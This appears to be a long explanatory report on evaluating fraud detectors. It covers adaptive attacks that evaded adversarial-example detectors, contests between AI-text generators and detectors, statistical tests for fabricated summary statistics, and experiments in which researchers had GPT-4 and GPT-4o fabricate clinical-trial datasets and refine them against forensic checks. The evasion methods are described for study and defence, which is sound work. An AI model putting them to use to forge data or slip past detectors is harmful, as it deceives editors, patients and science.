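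One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the adversary was unaware of it. With full knowledge of the detector, Carlini and Wagner evaded it every time by changing the images only about 10% more than before. They then used a surrogate trained on half of the data to attack a detector trained on the other half, and succeeded 98% of the time. They evaded all ten detectors they tested. The most resistant one added randomness to the classifier, which forced them to make changes about five times as large on small colour photographs, but these were still invisible to people.

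Some detectors did badly even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. One caught 99% of the images from simple attacks but only 81% from a stronger attack, while flagging 28% of authentic images, so its likelihood ratio against the stronger attack was about 3. The unadapted fakes in step 3 should come from the best generator available, because a crude one makes the test look better than it is. Carlini and Wagner advised developers to attack their own detectors with full knowledge of them, and to report at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

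Developers largely took up the first part of this advice, but it did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 using already well-known techniques. They sent their results to the developers, and 12 of the 13 teams replied and confirmed them.

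One of the 13 was a statistical test that added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted more than they would for an unaltered image. Its developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. They had tried an attack that made altered images withstand the noise, but it also made the classifier unusually confident about them, and the test detected this. Tramèr and colleagues instead made altered images whose scores resembled those of an unaltered image from another class. The test caught 17% of these, and 10% when the attack was more elaborate. After a further adjustment to deal with the noise, it caught none, though it did flag some unaltered images.

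Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive evaluation. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops only that attack. A defender who runs a standard package of attacks has therefore made only a preliminary check. Adapting by hand also makes evaluations harder to compare, since the measured TPR depends partly on the skill of whoever adapted the generator.

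The pattern has continued. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews this history and finds that no current defence is robust in practice, provably guaranteed and scalable all at once. The defences in these studies protect image classifiers and, in one case, audio classifiers, so the results can't be used to estimate the TPR of a test on tables or text. But it would be easy to repeat the developers' mistake when evaluating such a test. They showed that a detector recognised the output of particular attacks and took this as evidence that it would recognise any attack.

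### Contests between generator and detector teams

In a contest, different people build the test and adapt the generator, so those adapting the generator have no reason to make the test look good. The longest-running example for text forensics is PAN, a workshop series that began in 2007. Since 2024, it has organised the Voight-Kampff task with ELOQUENT, a group of contests on the quality of language models. PAN teams submit detectors, and ELOQUENT teams submit machine-written texts meant to fool them. NIST also runs an evaluation called GenAI, with generator and detector teams.

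*Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The organisers had ChatGPT summarise 22 human-written texts and gave the summaries to the generator teams, who produced new texts from them. The detectors ran on the organisers' platform as software packages that their developers could no longer change. PAN's own test data also included texts from language models that the organisers had left out of the training data.

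The best of the 24 detectors had a mean score of 0.99 across several accuracy measures, on a test set in which the ELOQUENT texts were a small part. The generator teams did much better against the average detector. On the hardest set of texts, the detectors missed 63% on average and flagged 15% of the human texts, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute the false positives entirely to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, but two texts out of 22 could account for a false positive rate of at most 9%. The small number of texts also limits how precisely the contest can measure any one detector. A detector that caught none of 22 texts could still have a true TPR as high as 13%.

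The organisers kept the format for 2026. Under the rules in PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, each detector must give every text a score between 0 and 1, judge each text separately, and run without any outside connection. Teams may answer 0.5 when they cannot decide. The language models that wrote the machine texts were instructed to imitate particular human authors, and the test set may include texts from new models and texts disguised in unannounced ways.

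The ranking uses the AUROC and four other measures, but not the TPR at a fixed low FPR. This is a drawback because a detector with a high AUROC can still flag many human texts. The organisers' own baseline, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, has an AUROC of 0.996 on the validation data. In a sample output with the same scores, it flags 98.8% of machine texts and 5.2% of human ones. About 97% of the flagged texts are machine-written, partly because 64% of the validation texts are. If 2% of texts were machine-written, the same error rates would make only 28% of flagged texts machine-written.

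In *Residuals of Humanity*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) got 65 of 66 texts past a surrogate detector, but their two entries finished only sixth and seventh against the 2026 contest's unseen detectors. Generator teams cannot query those detectors, so the contest measures how well an adversary can evade detection using only a surrogate or general knowledge. A detector that does well in the contest may still fail against an adversary who can see its scores.

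PAN has also added a watermarking task, described in *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026). Teams submit software that hides a signal in an existing text, the organisers alter the text in ways they do not disclose, and the software then has to find the signal. The platform keeps no information between the two steps, so the software cannot use a record of which texts it marked.

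### How evaluations mislead

Weak adaptation is the hardest error to notice, because a failed attack looks the same as a strong test. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector based on randomness, it still caught 60% of their images. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly robust detector. Carlini and Wagner worked out why the attack was failing, changed what it optimised, and succeeded 98% of the time. Attack strength also varied among the contest entries. In 2025, one team disguised text from a single language model in several ways, and the detectors missed between 8% and 61% of the texts, depending on the method.

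A defender can guard against this by increasing the adversary's budget until the TPR stops falling. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a defence whose developers seemed to them to have done everything right. A better attack lowered one version's accuracy on altered images from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of attack steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered it by only about one more percentage point. This made them fairly confident that the result was close to the truth, though they acknowledged that it wasn't proof. Improving the attack's objective had made far more difference than adding steps, so a defender should try several objectives as well as a larger budget.

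Evaluating a test through a surrogate can also make it look too strong. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best attacks through a surrogate typically succeed less than half of the time, so they can't disprove a claim that a defence stops half of all attacks. The 98% success rate in the 2017 study came from a surrogate with the same design as the target and similar training data. A defender who owns the test can adapt to it directly, without guessing how similar a forger's surrogate would be. Attacks through a surrogate are still worth measuring if outsiders have no access to the test, but the defender should report them separately.

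Unusable fakes can make a test look better or worse than it is. Bevendorff and colleagues ran some machine-generated texts through a paraphrasing program for their 2025 test data, and it often produced long runs of spaces and punctuation or apparently random fragments. A detector deserves no credit for catching such texts. A fake can also evade the test because adaptation has destroyed its content. Ranganath and Ramesh checked whether each paraphrase and its original implied each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary paraphrases scored 0.97 and those tuned for evasion scored 0.32, so some of the successful evasions may no longer have said what the forger wanted.

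Even without an adversary, the FPR can change when a threshold set on one population is used on another. Suppose authentic scores are normally distributed, and the defender sets the threshold for an FPR of 1%. If authentic files in another field score half a standard deviation higher on average, the FPR there is 3.4%, and if they score a full standard deviation higher, it is 9.2%. A TPR reported "at 1% FPR" then doesn't describe the test as used in that field.

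The choice of authentic data can even create a difference that looks like a sign of forgery. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that appeared to separate altered handwritten digits from authentic ones by their statistical structure. They traced the difference to the edges of the images. The authentic digits had blank borders because of how the collection was assembled, and the attacks had left faint marks in those borders. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, which have no such borders.

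## Tests on reported means, digits and baseline tables

Readers of a paper usually see only summaries of its data, such as means, standard deviations and p-values. A forger can make up plausible summaries and type them into a table, or simulate a record for each participant and calculate the summaries from those records. Most public tests on summaries look for signs that the numbers were made up directly, and they lose nearly all their power when the summaries are calculated from simulated records.

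### Impossible means

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives the example of 28 people who answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 5.19. Each answer is a whole number, so the total is too. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers can have a mean of 5.19.

With 28 participants, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur. A forger who picks a mean's ending at random therefore passes about 28% of the time, and five such means all pass 0.2% of the time. The test weakens as groups grow. With 75 participants, a random ending passes 75% of the time, and six all pass 18% of the time. With 100 or more, every ending is possible. Averaging several questions into one score has the same effect as adding participants, so 25 people who each answer five questions count as 125.

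A mean calculated from simulated whole-number answers always passes GRIM, because it is a whole-number total divided by the number of participants, so a forger can pass the test without having heard of it. This may be why GRIM did so badly in Crone's comparison of retracted and control papers. Most of the retracted papers date from 2005 to 2015, before Brown and Heathers published the test, so these papers can't have been written to evade it. The forgers may have invented individual answers and let software calculate the means.

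Honest papers often fail GRIM. Brown and Heathers searched 260 psychology articles and found 71 they could test. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. They requested the data behind the 21 most serious cases and received data or enough detail to check nine of them. All nine contained real reporting errors. One research team had used a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. Others had missing answers, or had excluded participants without correcting the reported sample size. In one case, Brown and Heathers had misread an average of several questions as a single question.

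A GRIM failure is a good reason to ask for the data, but it is weak evidence of fraud. If nearly all of the 71 papers were honest, about half of honest papers fail at least once. Even if every fabricated paper failed, the likelihood ratio would be about 2, which would raise a 2% probability of fabrication to 4%. Several impossible means in one paper would have a ratio of at most 4.4, which would raise it to 8%. Crone found at least one impossible mean in 11 of 103 papers, which would allow a ratio of up to about 9.

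### GRIMMER, SPRITE and Statcheck

GRIMMER extends the same reasoning to standard deviations. According to *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to the scrutiny software package, the mean must pass GRIM and some set of whole numbers with a matching total must produce the reported standard deviation. Suppose the researchers in the GRIM example correct their mean to 5.18, for a total of 145, but still report a standard deviation of 1.34. Because the 28 answers are whole numbers, their squares must also add up to a whole number. A sum of 799 would give a standard deviation of 1.33 and a sum of 800 would give 1.35, so 1.34 is impossible. In Crone's sample, 2.4% of the mean and standard deviation pairs in retracted papers failed GRIMMER, compared with 1.5% in the controls.

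For a small sample, SPRITE may find very few possible datasets. If 20 people answer on a 1-to-7 scale, with a mean of 6.50 and a standard deviation of 1.40, only two sets of answers fit. One has sixteen 7s, two 6s, a 5 and a 1, and the other has seventeen 7s, a 6, a 3 and a 2. The examiner must judge whether real people would have answered like that, which depends on the question. Larger samples usually allow too many sets to list, so the examiner looks at a selection.

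A p-value and test statistic copied from the same software output will pass Statcheck, whether or not the data are real. An exact match between a test result and the reported means can be more suspicious than a mismatch. Statistical software calculates a test from unrounded numbers, so recalculating it from a paper's rounded means often gives a slightly different answer. Brown and Heathers point out that if the recalculated result matches exactly and one of the means is impossible, the author may have typed invented means into an online calculator. A forger who calculates the means and the test from simulated records leaves neither sign.

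### First digits and last digits

Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers that spread over several orders of magnitude. The probability that a number begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Steady growth gives an intuition for this. A quantity has to double to get from 100 to 200, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with 1 as its first digit.

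Much research data does not meet the conditions for Benford's law. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, lists them: a scale with a true zero, values that range from about 1 to 1,000,000, no preference for round numbers and no cut-offs. Adult heights in centimetres do not qualify, since nearly all begin with 1. Crone cites studies in accounting, medicine and biology in which the law separated fraudulent papers from legitimate ones, so it can work where the conditions hold. Hartgerink also cites evidence that people may be able to invent numbers that follow the law.

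An experiment by Hartgerink shows that a Benford test can fail when an examiner ignores its conditions. The experiment compared 21 genuine datasets from the Stroop task with 28 that researchers had made up on request. In this task, people name the ink colour of a printed word such as "red", and they respond more slowly when the word names a different colour. A Benford test on the mean response times flagged every dataset, genuine or fabricated. The AUROC was below 0.04, which means that the fabricated data almost always fitted Benford's law better than the genuine data. The invented response times varied more, so their first digits varied more too.

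The last digits of precise measurements should be roughly uniform, with each digit from 0 to 9 appearing about 10% of the time. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. Suppose a forger types 200 values in which 7 and 8 each appear 15% of the time and the other eight digits 8.75% each. The expected count for authentic data is 20 per digit, but the forger's digits average 30 for 7 and 8 and 17.5 for the rest. The chi-squared statistic squares each difference from 20, divides it by 20 and adds up the results. The forger's preferences contribute

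2 × 10²/20 + 8 × 2.5²/20 = 12.5,

and chance variation adds about 9, so the expected chi-squared is about 21.5. The critical value, which authentic data exceed 5% of the time, is 16.9.

The test flags about two-thirds of the forger's files, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 14, and misses the rest because the statistic varies from file to file. With 400 values per file it would flag about 97%, but with 50, the minimum that Hartgerink gives for the test, it would flag only about 18%.

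If the forger's last digits are uniform, the expected chi-squared is about 9, the same as for authentic data. The test then flags 5% of the forger's files, however many values they contain. Simulated measurements have uniform last digits without any effort by the forger, as long as the values have enough digits. In Hartgerink's simulation of a normal distribution, the first two digits were clearly uneven, but the third was close to uniform. A forger who used every digit exactly 20 times would get a chi-squared of zero, which is suspiciously low, but digit counts in simulated data vary as much as they do in real data.

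Honest data can fail the last-digit test because of rounding or unit conversion. A nurse may read a dial to the nearest 5. Heights between 63 and 72 inches, measured in whole inches and converted to whole centimetres, always end in 0, 3, 5 or 8. An examiner should therefore compare the digits with those of authentic data recorded in the same way, and use the uniform distribution only if such data follow it.

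The last-digit test did no better than the Benford test in the Stroop experiment. According to *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, a 2019 working paper on the same research, digit tests performed at chance level. But each test used only 25 values, half the recommended minimum, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the last-digit test performs on larger files.

### Baseline tables in randomised trials

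Reports of clinical trials usually include a baseline table, which gives the average age, weight and other characteristics of each group before treatment. If the researchers assigned patients to groups at random, any difference between the groups in this table is due to chance. The p-value for a difference is the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large. For continuous measurements, random assignment makes all p-values from 0 to 1 equally likely, so about a tenth should be above 0.9 and a tenth below 0.1.

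Suppose each group in a trial has 50 patients, and the standard deviation of age is 10 years. The difference between the two average ages has a standard error of 2 years. In only about 10% of honest trials would the averages be within three months of each other, giving a p-value above 0.9. A forger who thinks that randomisation makes groups nearly identical may produce a match this close for every characteristic. With five independent characteristics, this would happen by chance in only one of 100,000 honest trials.

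John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, developed this idea into a screening method. According to Retraction Watch (2017), the method checks for too many p-values near one, where groups are too alike, or near zero, where they are too different. Carlisle applied it to 5,087 trials in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). Pharmaceutical Manufacturer, a trade publication, reports that the trials appeared between 2000 and 2015 in two leading general medical journals and six anaesthesia journals. The statistician Stephen Senn writes in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* (2017) that the analysis covered 29,789 variables and 72,261 means.

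Mo and colleagues report that a strict threshold flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials, or roughly 80. A comparison of authors also picked out Boldt, Fujii and Reuben, who each had several retracted trials. That result is encouraging, but it does not give the method's true positive rate for forgers who remain unknown. Carlisle acknowledges in the paper's title that fabrication is only one possible reason for a flag.

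One objection is that baseline variables are often correlated. If two groups happen to differ in weight, they will probably differ in body mass index too, and a method that treats the two variables as independent counts the same coincidence twice. This is a more serious problem when groups are flagged for looking too different than when they are flagged for looking too alike. Two independent p-values are both below 0.01 in one of 10,000 trials, but if the variables have a correlation of 0.8, this happens in about one of 300. The same correlation raises the frequency of two p-values above 0.99 only from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,000. Correlation matters more for both kinds of flag when many related variables are involved. An examiner can keep one variable from each related set, or simulate trials with realistic correlations, which have to come from other data because papers rarely print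 them.

Rounding causes the opposite problem by making groups look too alike. In the example above, if averages were rounded to whole years, about one honest trial in five would report identical average ages, and the p-value calculated from its table would be exactly 1. With 500 patients in each group, about half would. The examiner can account for this by simulating trials, rounding their means in the same way and comparing the table with those. Senn describes Carlisle's precaution, which was to calculate each p-value by three methods and keep the one closest to 0.5. This reduces the number of extreme values, but the rounding error remains if all three methods use the same rounded means.

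Papers sometimes label the standard error of a mean as the standard deviation. With 50 patients per group, this makes the spread look about seven times smaller than it was, so an ordinary 2-year difference in mean age between the groups gets a p-value of less than one in a billion. An examiner should therefore check the labels before treating an extremely small p-value as suspicious.

All of these problems affect honest trials. A forger who simulates patients and randomly assigns them to groups follows the same procedure as an honest trialist, so the baseline p-values are uniform and the method flags the forged trial no more often than an authentic one. Combining many trials by the same author doesn't help detect this forger, though it can expose one who makes up the summary statistics directly. An examiner who can obtain individual patients' records has more to test.

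### Fabrication on request

Hartgerink asked researchers to fabricate data because retracted papers include only fabrications that were caught. In the first experiment, 39 researchers invented means and standard deviations for four studies of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. The invented results had to show a clear anchoring effect and no difference between men and women. A spreadsheet showed the researchers the statistical results as they typed. They knew that Hartgerink would use statistical tests to detect fabrication, but not which tests, and the three whose data were hardest to detect as fabricated earned a bonus. The comparison data came from 36 laboratories that had run the same studies.

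One test looked for too many high p-values where there should be no effect, as Carlisle's method does in part. For the difference between men and women, it flagged 12 of the 39 fabricated datasets and 6 of the 36 genuine ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. The fabricators had not made men and women too similar. They could see the p-values in the spreadsheet, whereas a forger who types a baseline table might not calculate them. Hartgerink suggests this kind of test may still work on results forgers do not see directly, such as patterns across several papers.

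Another test checked whether standard deviations were too similar. In one study by Dirk Smeesters, whose other results also varied too little, three groups of 15 people had standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. Only 1.2% of simulated studies produced standard deviations that close. In the experiment, the best version of this test flagged 9 of the 39 fabricated datasets and none of the genuine ones. But with only 36 genuine datasets, the true FPR could be as high as about 8%, so the likelihood ratio might be no more than 3.

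Hartgerink arrived at that version only after the planned ones had failed. The planned tests assumed that quantities as different as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day would vary by similar amounts. The planned test flagged none of the 75 datasets with one measure of similarity and all of them with another. The combination of tests that Hartgerink had registered in advance also performed poorly, flagging 19 of the 39 fabricated datasets and 16 of the 36 genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

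The size of the claimed effect worked better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median fabricated effect was 0.89 and the median genuine one 0.66, and the AUROC was about 0.74 in each of the four studies. Crone found the same tendency in published papers, where the median difference between groups was 0.95 standard deviations in retracted papers and 0.57 in the controls. Comparing each retracted paper with its own controls flagged 19 of the 36 with enough data. Crone did not run the same comparison on individual legitimate papers, so the FPR is unknown. Large effects may also have helped expose the retracted papers, in which case the test would do worse on undiscovered forgeries.

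Inflated effects were harder to detect when fabricators used random number generators. Eleven of Hartgerink's fabricators said they had used one. The AUROC for effect size averaged 0.60 for this group and 0.80 for the other 28. The AUROC for the similarity of standard deviations differed less, at 0.78 for the group and 0.85 for the others. The groups were small, the participants had chosen their own methods, and Hartgerink had not planned the comparison. The working paper describes the evidence on random number generators from both experiments as mixed. A forger who uses one still has to choose a realistic effect size and a realistic amount of variation between people.

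A forger who knows about the effect size test can easily report a smaller effect. With 25 people in each group, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, the median in Crone's control papers, is just large enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. The forger can therefore report an ordinary effect and still have a publishable result. The economist Chris Blattman raised the general problem when commenting on a paper that had exposed two fraudulent psychologists through their reported means and standard deviations. He remarked that someone who understood the method could falsify data better.

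### Careless forgers

Forgers could not tune their data against a test that didn't exist yet, and they can't change numbers already in print. GRIM and the last-digit test therefore keep their full power on older papers whose authors typed in made-up numbers, and so does Carlisle's method when the author typed in a made-up baseline table. All three tests also still work on new papers by forgers who haven't read about them, and on honest results that someone later altered in a table without changing the underlying records.

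How informative a GRIM result is then depends on how many forgers still make up their summary statistics directly. Suppose 30% do, and GRIM catches almost all of them, while the other 70% simulate records and always pass. If 10% of honest papers fail, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 2% probability of fabrication to about 6%. A pass lowers it only to 1.6%. An editor can reasonably ask for the data after a failure, but has little reason to change their opinion of a paper after a pass.

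Checking a mean takes seconds and can lead to a correction even when nobody has committed fraud. Brown and Heathers found mistakes in every dataset they managed to check, some requiring extensive corrections. False positives do more harm when an examiner publishes accusations instead of asking questions. The working paper on Hartgerink's experiments advises against applying fabrication tests widely or automatically, and recommends comparing a suspect dataset with genuine data on the same topic.

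## Tests on whole datasets made by language models

An examiner with a complete data file can check details that a published table leaves out, such as patients' names, visit dates, missing entries and how one column varies with another. Someone inventing a file by hand needs time to get all of these right. A language model can write a file of several hundred patients in minutes, and write another when someone points out the flaws in the first.

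### A fabricated eye-surgery trial

In 2023, Italian eye researchers Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare used OpenAI's GPT-4 to fabricate data for a clinical trial that never took place. The data compared two corneal transplant operations for keratoconus, a condition in which the cornea thins. Medical Device Network reports that the researchers deliberately chose a conclusion without scientific support, that one operation gives worse results than the other. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for up to two years after surgery.

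Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the fake data at *Nature*'s request. Wilkinson thought the data superficially plausible, and the two found inconsistencies only after examining it thoroughly. AIPressRoom's *ChatGPT creates persuasive, phony medical report* (2023) mentions that too many of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8.

Matthias Wjst got the file from the Italian researchers, and his blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* lists seven flaws in the data. No values were missing, some duplicate entries made no sense, and patients' names did not match their recorded sex. Many patients were exactly 17 years old, some operations took place at weekends, and a measure of eyesight had only five different values. The second and third digits of two measurements were unevenly distributed.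 Wjst found no major fault in the correlations between variables, but said a real clinical dataset would have helped him judge them.

Some of these flaws are much stronger evidence than others. If a generator picks dates without regard to the day of the week, about 29% of operations fall on a weekend, whereas hospitals rarely schedule elective surgery then. The lack of missing values is weaker evidence than Wjst suggests. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, started with 23,843 authentic hospital records of hip fracture patients, 49% of which lacked at least one of the 12 values needed. They dropped the incomplete records, as many analysts do, so their authentic file had no gaps either. An examiner needs to know whether a file is raw or cleaned before treating completeness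 as suspicious.

Wjst concluded that making a credible dataset was much harder than *Nature*'s news report implied. But most of the flaws on the list are easy to describe in a sentence, and a forger can give the model those descriptions. Wjst later worked with Taloni and others to test what happens when a forger does this.

### Feeding the findings back

For *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) invented three clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. In November 2024, they had GPT-4o write 12 "unrefined" datasets for these studies and ran forensic checks on them. They then customised GPT-4o with detailed instructions based on the results, had it write 12 "refined" datasets, and repeated the checks.

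The unrefined datasets failed 103 of 304 checks, or 33.9%. Taloni, Coco and colleagues counted 12 mismatches between names and gender, 12 cases of baseline visits at weekends and nine of wrongly calculated ages. They also counted seven cases of repetitive last digits, four of values that lacked the expected uniformity, six of suspiciously shaped distributions and 12 of very weak correlations between study variables. The refined datasets failed 14 of 304 checks, or 4.6%. Four of the 12 refined datasets passed as authentic, while the others had suspicious distribution shapes or other problems.

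The failure rate fell by 29.3 percentage points (95% interval 23.5 to 35.1). The interval is calculated as if all 608 results were independent. Each dataset contributed about 25 results, and a single flaw in how the model generates data can cause several failures in the same dataset. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, though the drop is still far too big to be due to chance.

It is harder to say how suspicious the eight failed datasets were, because the published summary gives no failure rate for authentic data. With about 25 checks per dataset, honest files will fail some of them by accident. The table compares the refined datasets with what 12 authentic ones would do under two assumed false positive rates, if the checks were independent:

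| Datasets | Checks failed, of 304 | Datasets with no failure, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Refined | 14 | 4 |
| Authentic, if each check has an FPR of 5% | 15 | 3 |
| Authentic, if each check has an FPR of 1% | 3 | 9 |

If authentic datasets failed each check 5% of the time, the usual level for a statistical test, the refined datasets would be as clean as authentic ones. A rule that flags any file with at least one failure would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so the flag would be worthless. At 1%, the ratio would be about 3. The true rate surely differs between checks, since a real clinic almost never records the wrong sex for most of its patients but may well have two variables that are unrelated. Wjst, for instance, had not expected a high correlation between eyesight before and after surgery. Running the same 25 or so checks on a few dozen authentic eye trials would show the true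 rates.

An examiner could also require a file to fail more than one check before flagging it. If each check has an FPR of 5%, fewer than 1% of authentic files fail five or more. A threshold of five would probably have caught most of the unrefined datasets, which failed an average of 8.6 checks each, but the refined ones failed an average of only 1.2.

The experiment used the same checks to refine the files and to evaluate the result. It therefore measures how well public tests work against an adapted generator, but not whether the refined files would have passed a held-out test. It also does not show how far a forger could go, because the refinement described was a single round. Even after one round, if a third of refined files pass, a forger who discards the failures needs to produce about three files for each one that passes.

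With only 12 refined datasets, the share that the checks catch could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, and newer models might write better data from the start or follow corrections more reliably. No direct replication with 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from studies that had newer models imitate authentic datasets without trying to evade a test.

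### Relations between columns

A forger can find the averages of a real patient population in published papers, but papers seldom report how all the variables relate to one another. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025, *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*) gave GPT-4o only the averages, had it write records for 6,166 surgical patients, and compared these records with those of the same number of real patients from a hospital in Seoul.

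When GPT-4o received only descriptions of the variables, it spread patients almost evenly across categories. Half of its patients had a blood transfusion during surgery, compared with 5% of the real ones. Barr and colleagues then supplied averages, ranges and proportions, and 12 of the 13 variables no longer differed significantly from the real data. The exception was body mass index (BMI), weight divided by the square of height, which GPT-4o had to calculate for each patient. It did the arithmetic correctly in the first dataset, so the difference in the second probably came from how it combined heights and weights.

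The published figures support this explanation. Tall people tend to be heavier, which keeps BMI within a fairly narrow range. Mean BMI was 23.32 in the real data and 23.60 in the synthetic data, and the confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 3.6 and 5.2. Drawing heights and weights independently, with the averages and spreads GPT-4o was given, would produce a mean BMI of 23.6 and a standard deviation of about 5. An examiner with 6,166 records would notice the excess spread at once, although height and weight both look right on their own.

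Momosaki and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three newer models in September 2026. They gave each model the means, standard deviations, ranges and proportions for 12 variables from 1,000 real patients with hip fractures, and asked it for 1,000 synthetic patients. They told the models to make the relations between variables clinically plausible but supplied no correlations. The Barthel Index in the table is a score from 0 to 100 for how well a person manages everyday tasks.

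| Quantity | Real | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supplied* | | | | |
| Mean stay in hospital, days | 31.8 | 39.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| Mean Barthel Index on admission | 15.9 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| *Not supplied: correlation between* | | | | |
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Barthel Index on admission and at discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
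| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

Gemini reproduced the supplied means almost perfectly, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed several of them. But Gemini's correlations were off by an average of 0.105, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude's data also included 24 patients who had received more rehabilitation than the Japanese fee schedule would allow for their time in hospital, whereas the real data included no such patients.

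The closeness of Gemini's match could itself reveal a forgery. The means of two independent samples of 1,000 patients from the same population typically differ by about 0.036 standard deviations. Gemini's means differed from the real ones by no more than about 0.002 standard deviations on any of nine variables. If the variables were independent, the chance of two such samples matching this closely would be far below one in a billion. An examiner who suspects that a forger worked from a particular published table can check for such close agreement.

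The study did not test detection, so it reports no TPR or FPR. The synthetic correlations differ from the real ones by much more than chance would explain in samples of this size. However, correlations may also differ between real hospitals, and an examiner comparing one hospital's file with another's needs to know by how much. Correlations also vary more by chance in smaller files. In a trial with 40 patients, a true correlation of 0.729 would usually come out between 0.54 and 0.85, so Gemini's 0.837 would not raise suspicion. Each model wrote only one dataset, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the models.

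A forger who knows the correlations between variables can supply them like any other statistic. This gets harder with more variables, since nine variables have 36 pairwise correlations and 50 have 1,225. Even a full set of pairwise correlations does not describe relations among three or more variables. The forger also needs a source for these values, but someone who already holds authentic patient records can have software learn the relations from them.

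### Fakes built from authentic records

Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, tested fakes built in this way, but with older statistical software instead of language models. Omics data measure thousands of genes or molecules at once. Theirs recorded copy number, the number of copies of a gene in a tumour, for 17,156 genes in 100 tumours. They made fake tumour records by three methods. The crudest picked random values within each gene's observed range. Another drew each gene's value from those of the real tumours. The third used imputation, which fills in missing data, to replace every value in a real tumour's record with a prediction based on the rest.

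Two neighbouring genes that were perfectly correlated in the real tumours had a correlation of 0.97 in the imputed fakes, while the other two methods lost the correlation entirely. Yet the imputed fakes were among the easiest to detect, apparently because the imputation software left some other trace. Bradshaw and Payne trained five classifiers on labelled examples, and four of them correctly identified every imputed fake and every real tumour. On fakes made from resampled values, the best classifier was right only 74% of the time, compared with 67% for labelling every sample real.

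Bradshaw and Payne then gave the classifiers only the frequencies of the first two digits after the decimal point. With these 20 numbers, the classifiers were 85% to 99% accurate on the resampled fakes and 96% to 100% accurate on the imputed ones. The test probably works on the resampled fakes, which are made of authentic values, because neighbouring genes in a real tumour often share the same copy number. The same digits then recur along the chromosome, and drawing each gene separately breaks up these runs. If so, the test detects a lost relation between genes, which a forger would not restore by only making the overall digit frequencies realistic.

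These accuracies apply to fakes made by the same methods as the training examples. Nobody adapted the fakes to the classifiers, and Bradshaw and Payne acknowledge that subtler ways to fabricate data exist. They also considered whether publishing would help forgers. They decided to release the code as a proof of concept, but said they would have withheld a ready-made tool.

### Sites and physical measurements

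In data from several hospitals, rows are related to each other, as are columns. Patients at one hospital share staff, equipment and a local population, so their measurements are slightly more similar to each other than to those of patients elsewhere. Suppose a trial has 20 hospitals with 50 patients each, and 5% of the variation in blood pressure lies between hospitals. The variance of the hospital averages would then be more than three times as large in authentic data as in data forged by drawing all 1,000 patients from one distribution. A test for too little variation between hospital averages, with a false positive rate of 5%, would catch about 98% of such forgeries.

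But the examiner has to know the 5% figure in advance. If an honest trial had standardised its measurements so well that only 1% of the variation lay between hospitals, the same test would flag it about 78% of the time. Dates are useful in a similar way, because recruitment, holidays and changes of equipment leave patterns that a forger who knows only the published averages cannot reproduce. The examiner needs the hospital's own records to check those patterns.

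For physical experiments, some of the relations come from the laws of physics. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, recorded the voltage and current in a short circuit containing diodes, which limit the voltage. They also had a language model write scripts to simulate the measurements, once given only basic facts about the circuit and once given the full experimental procedure.

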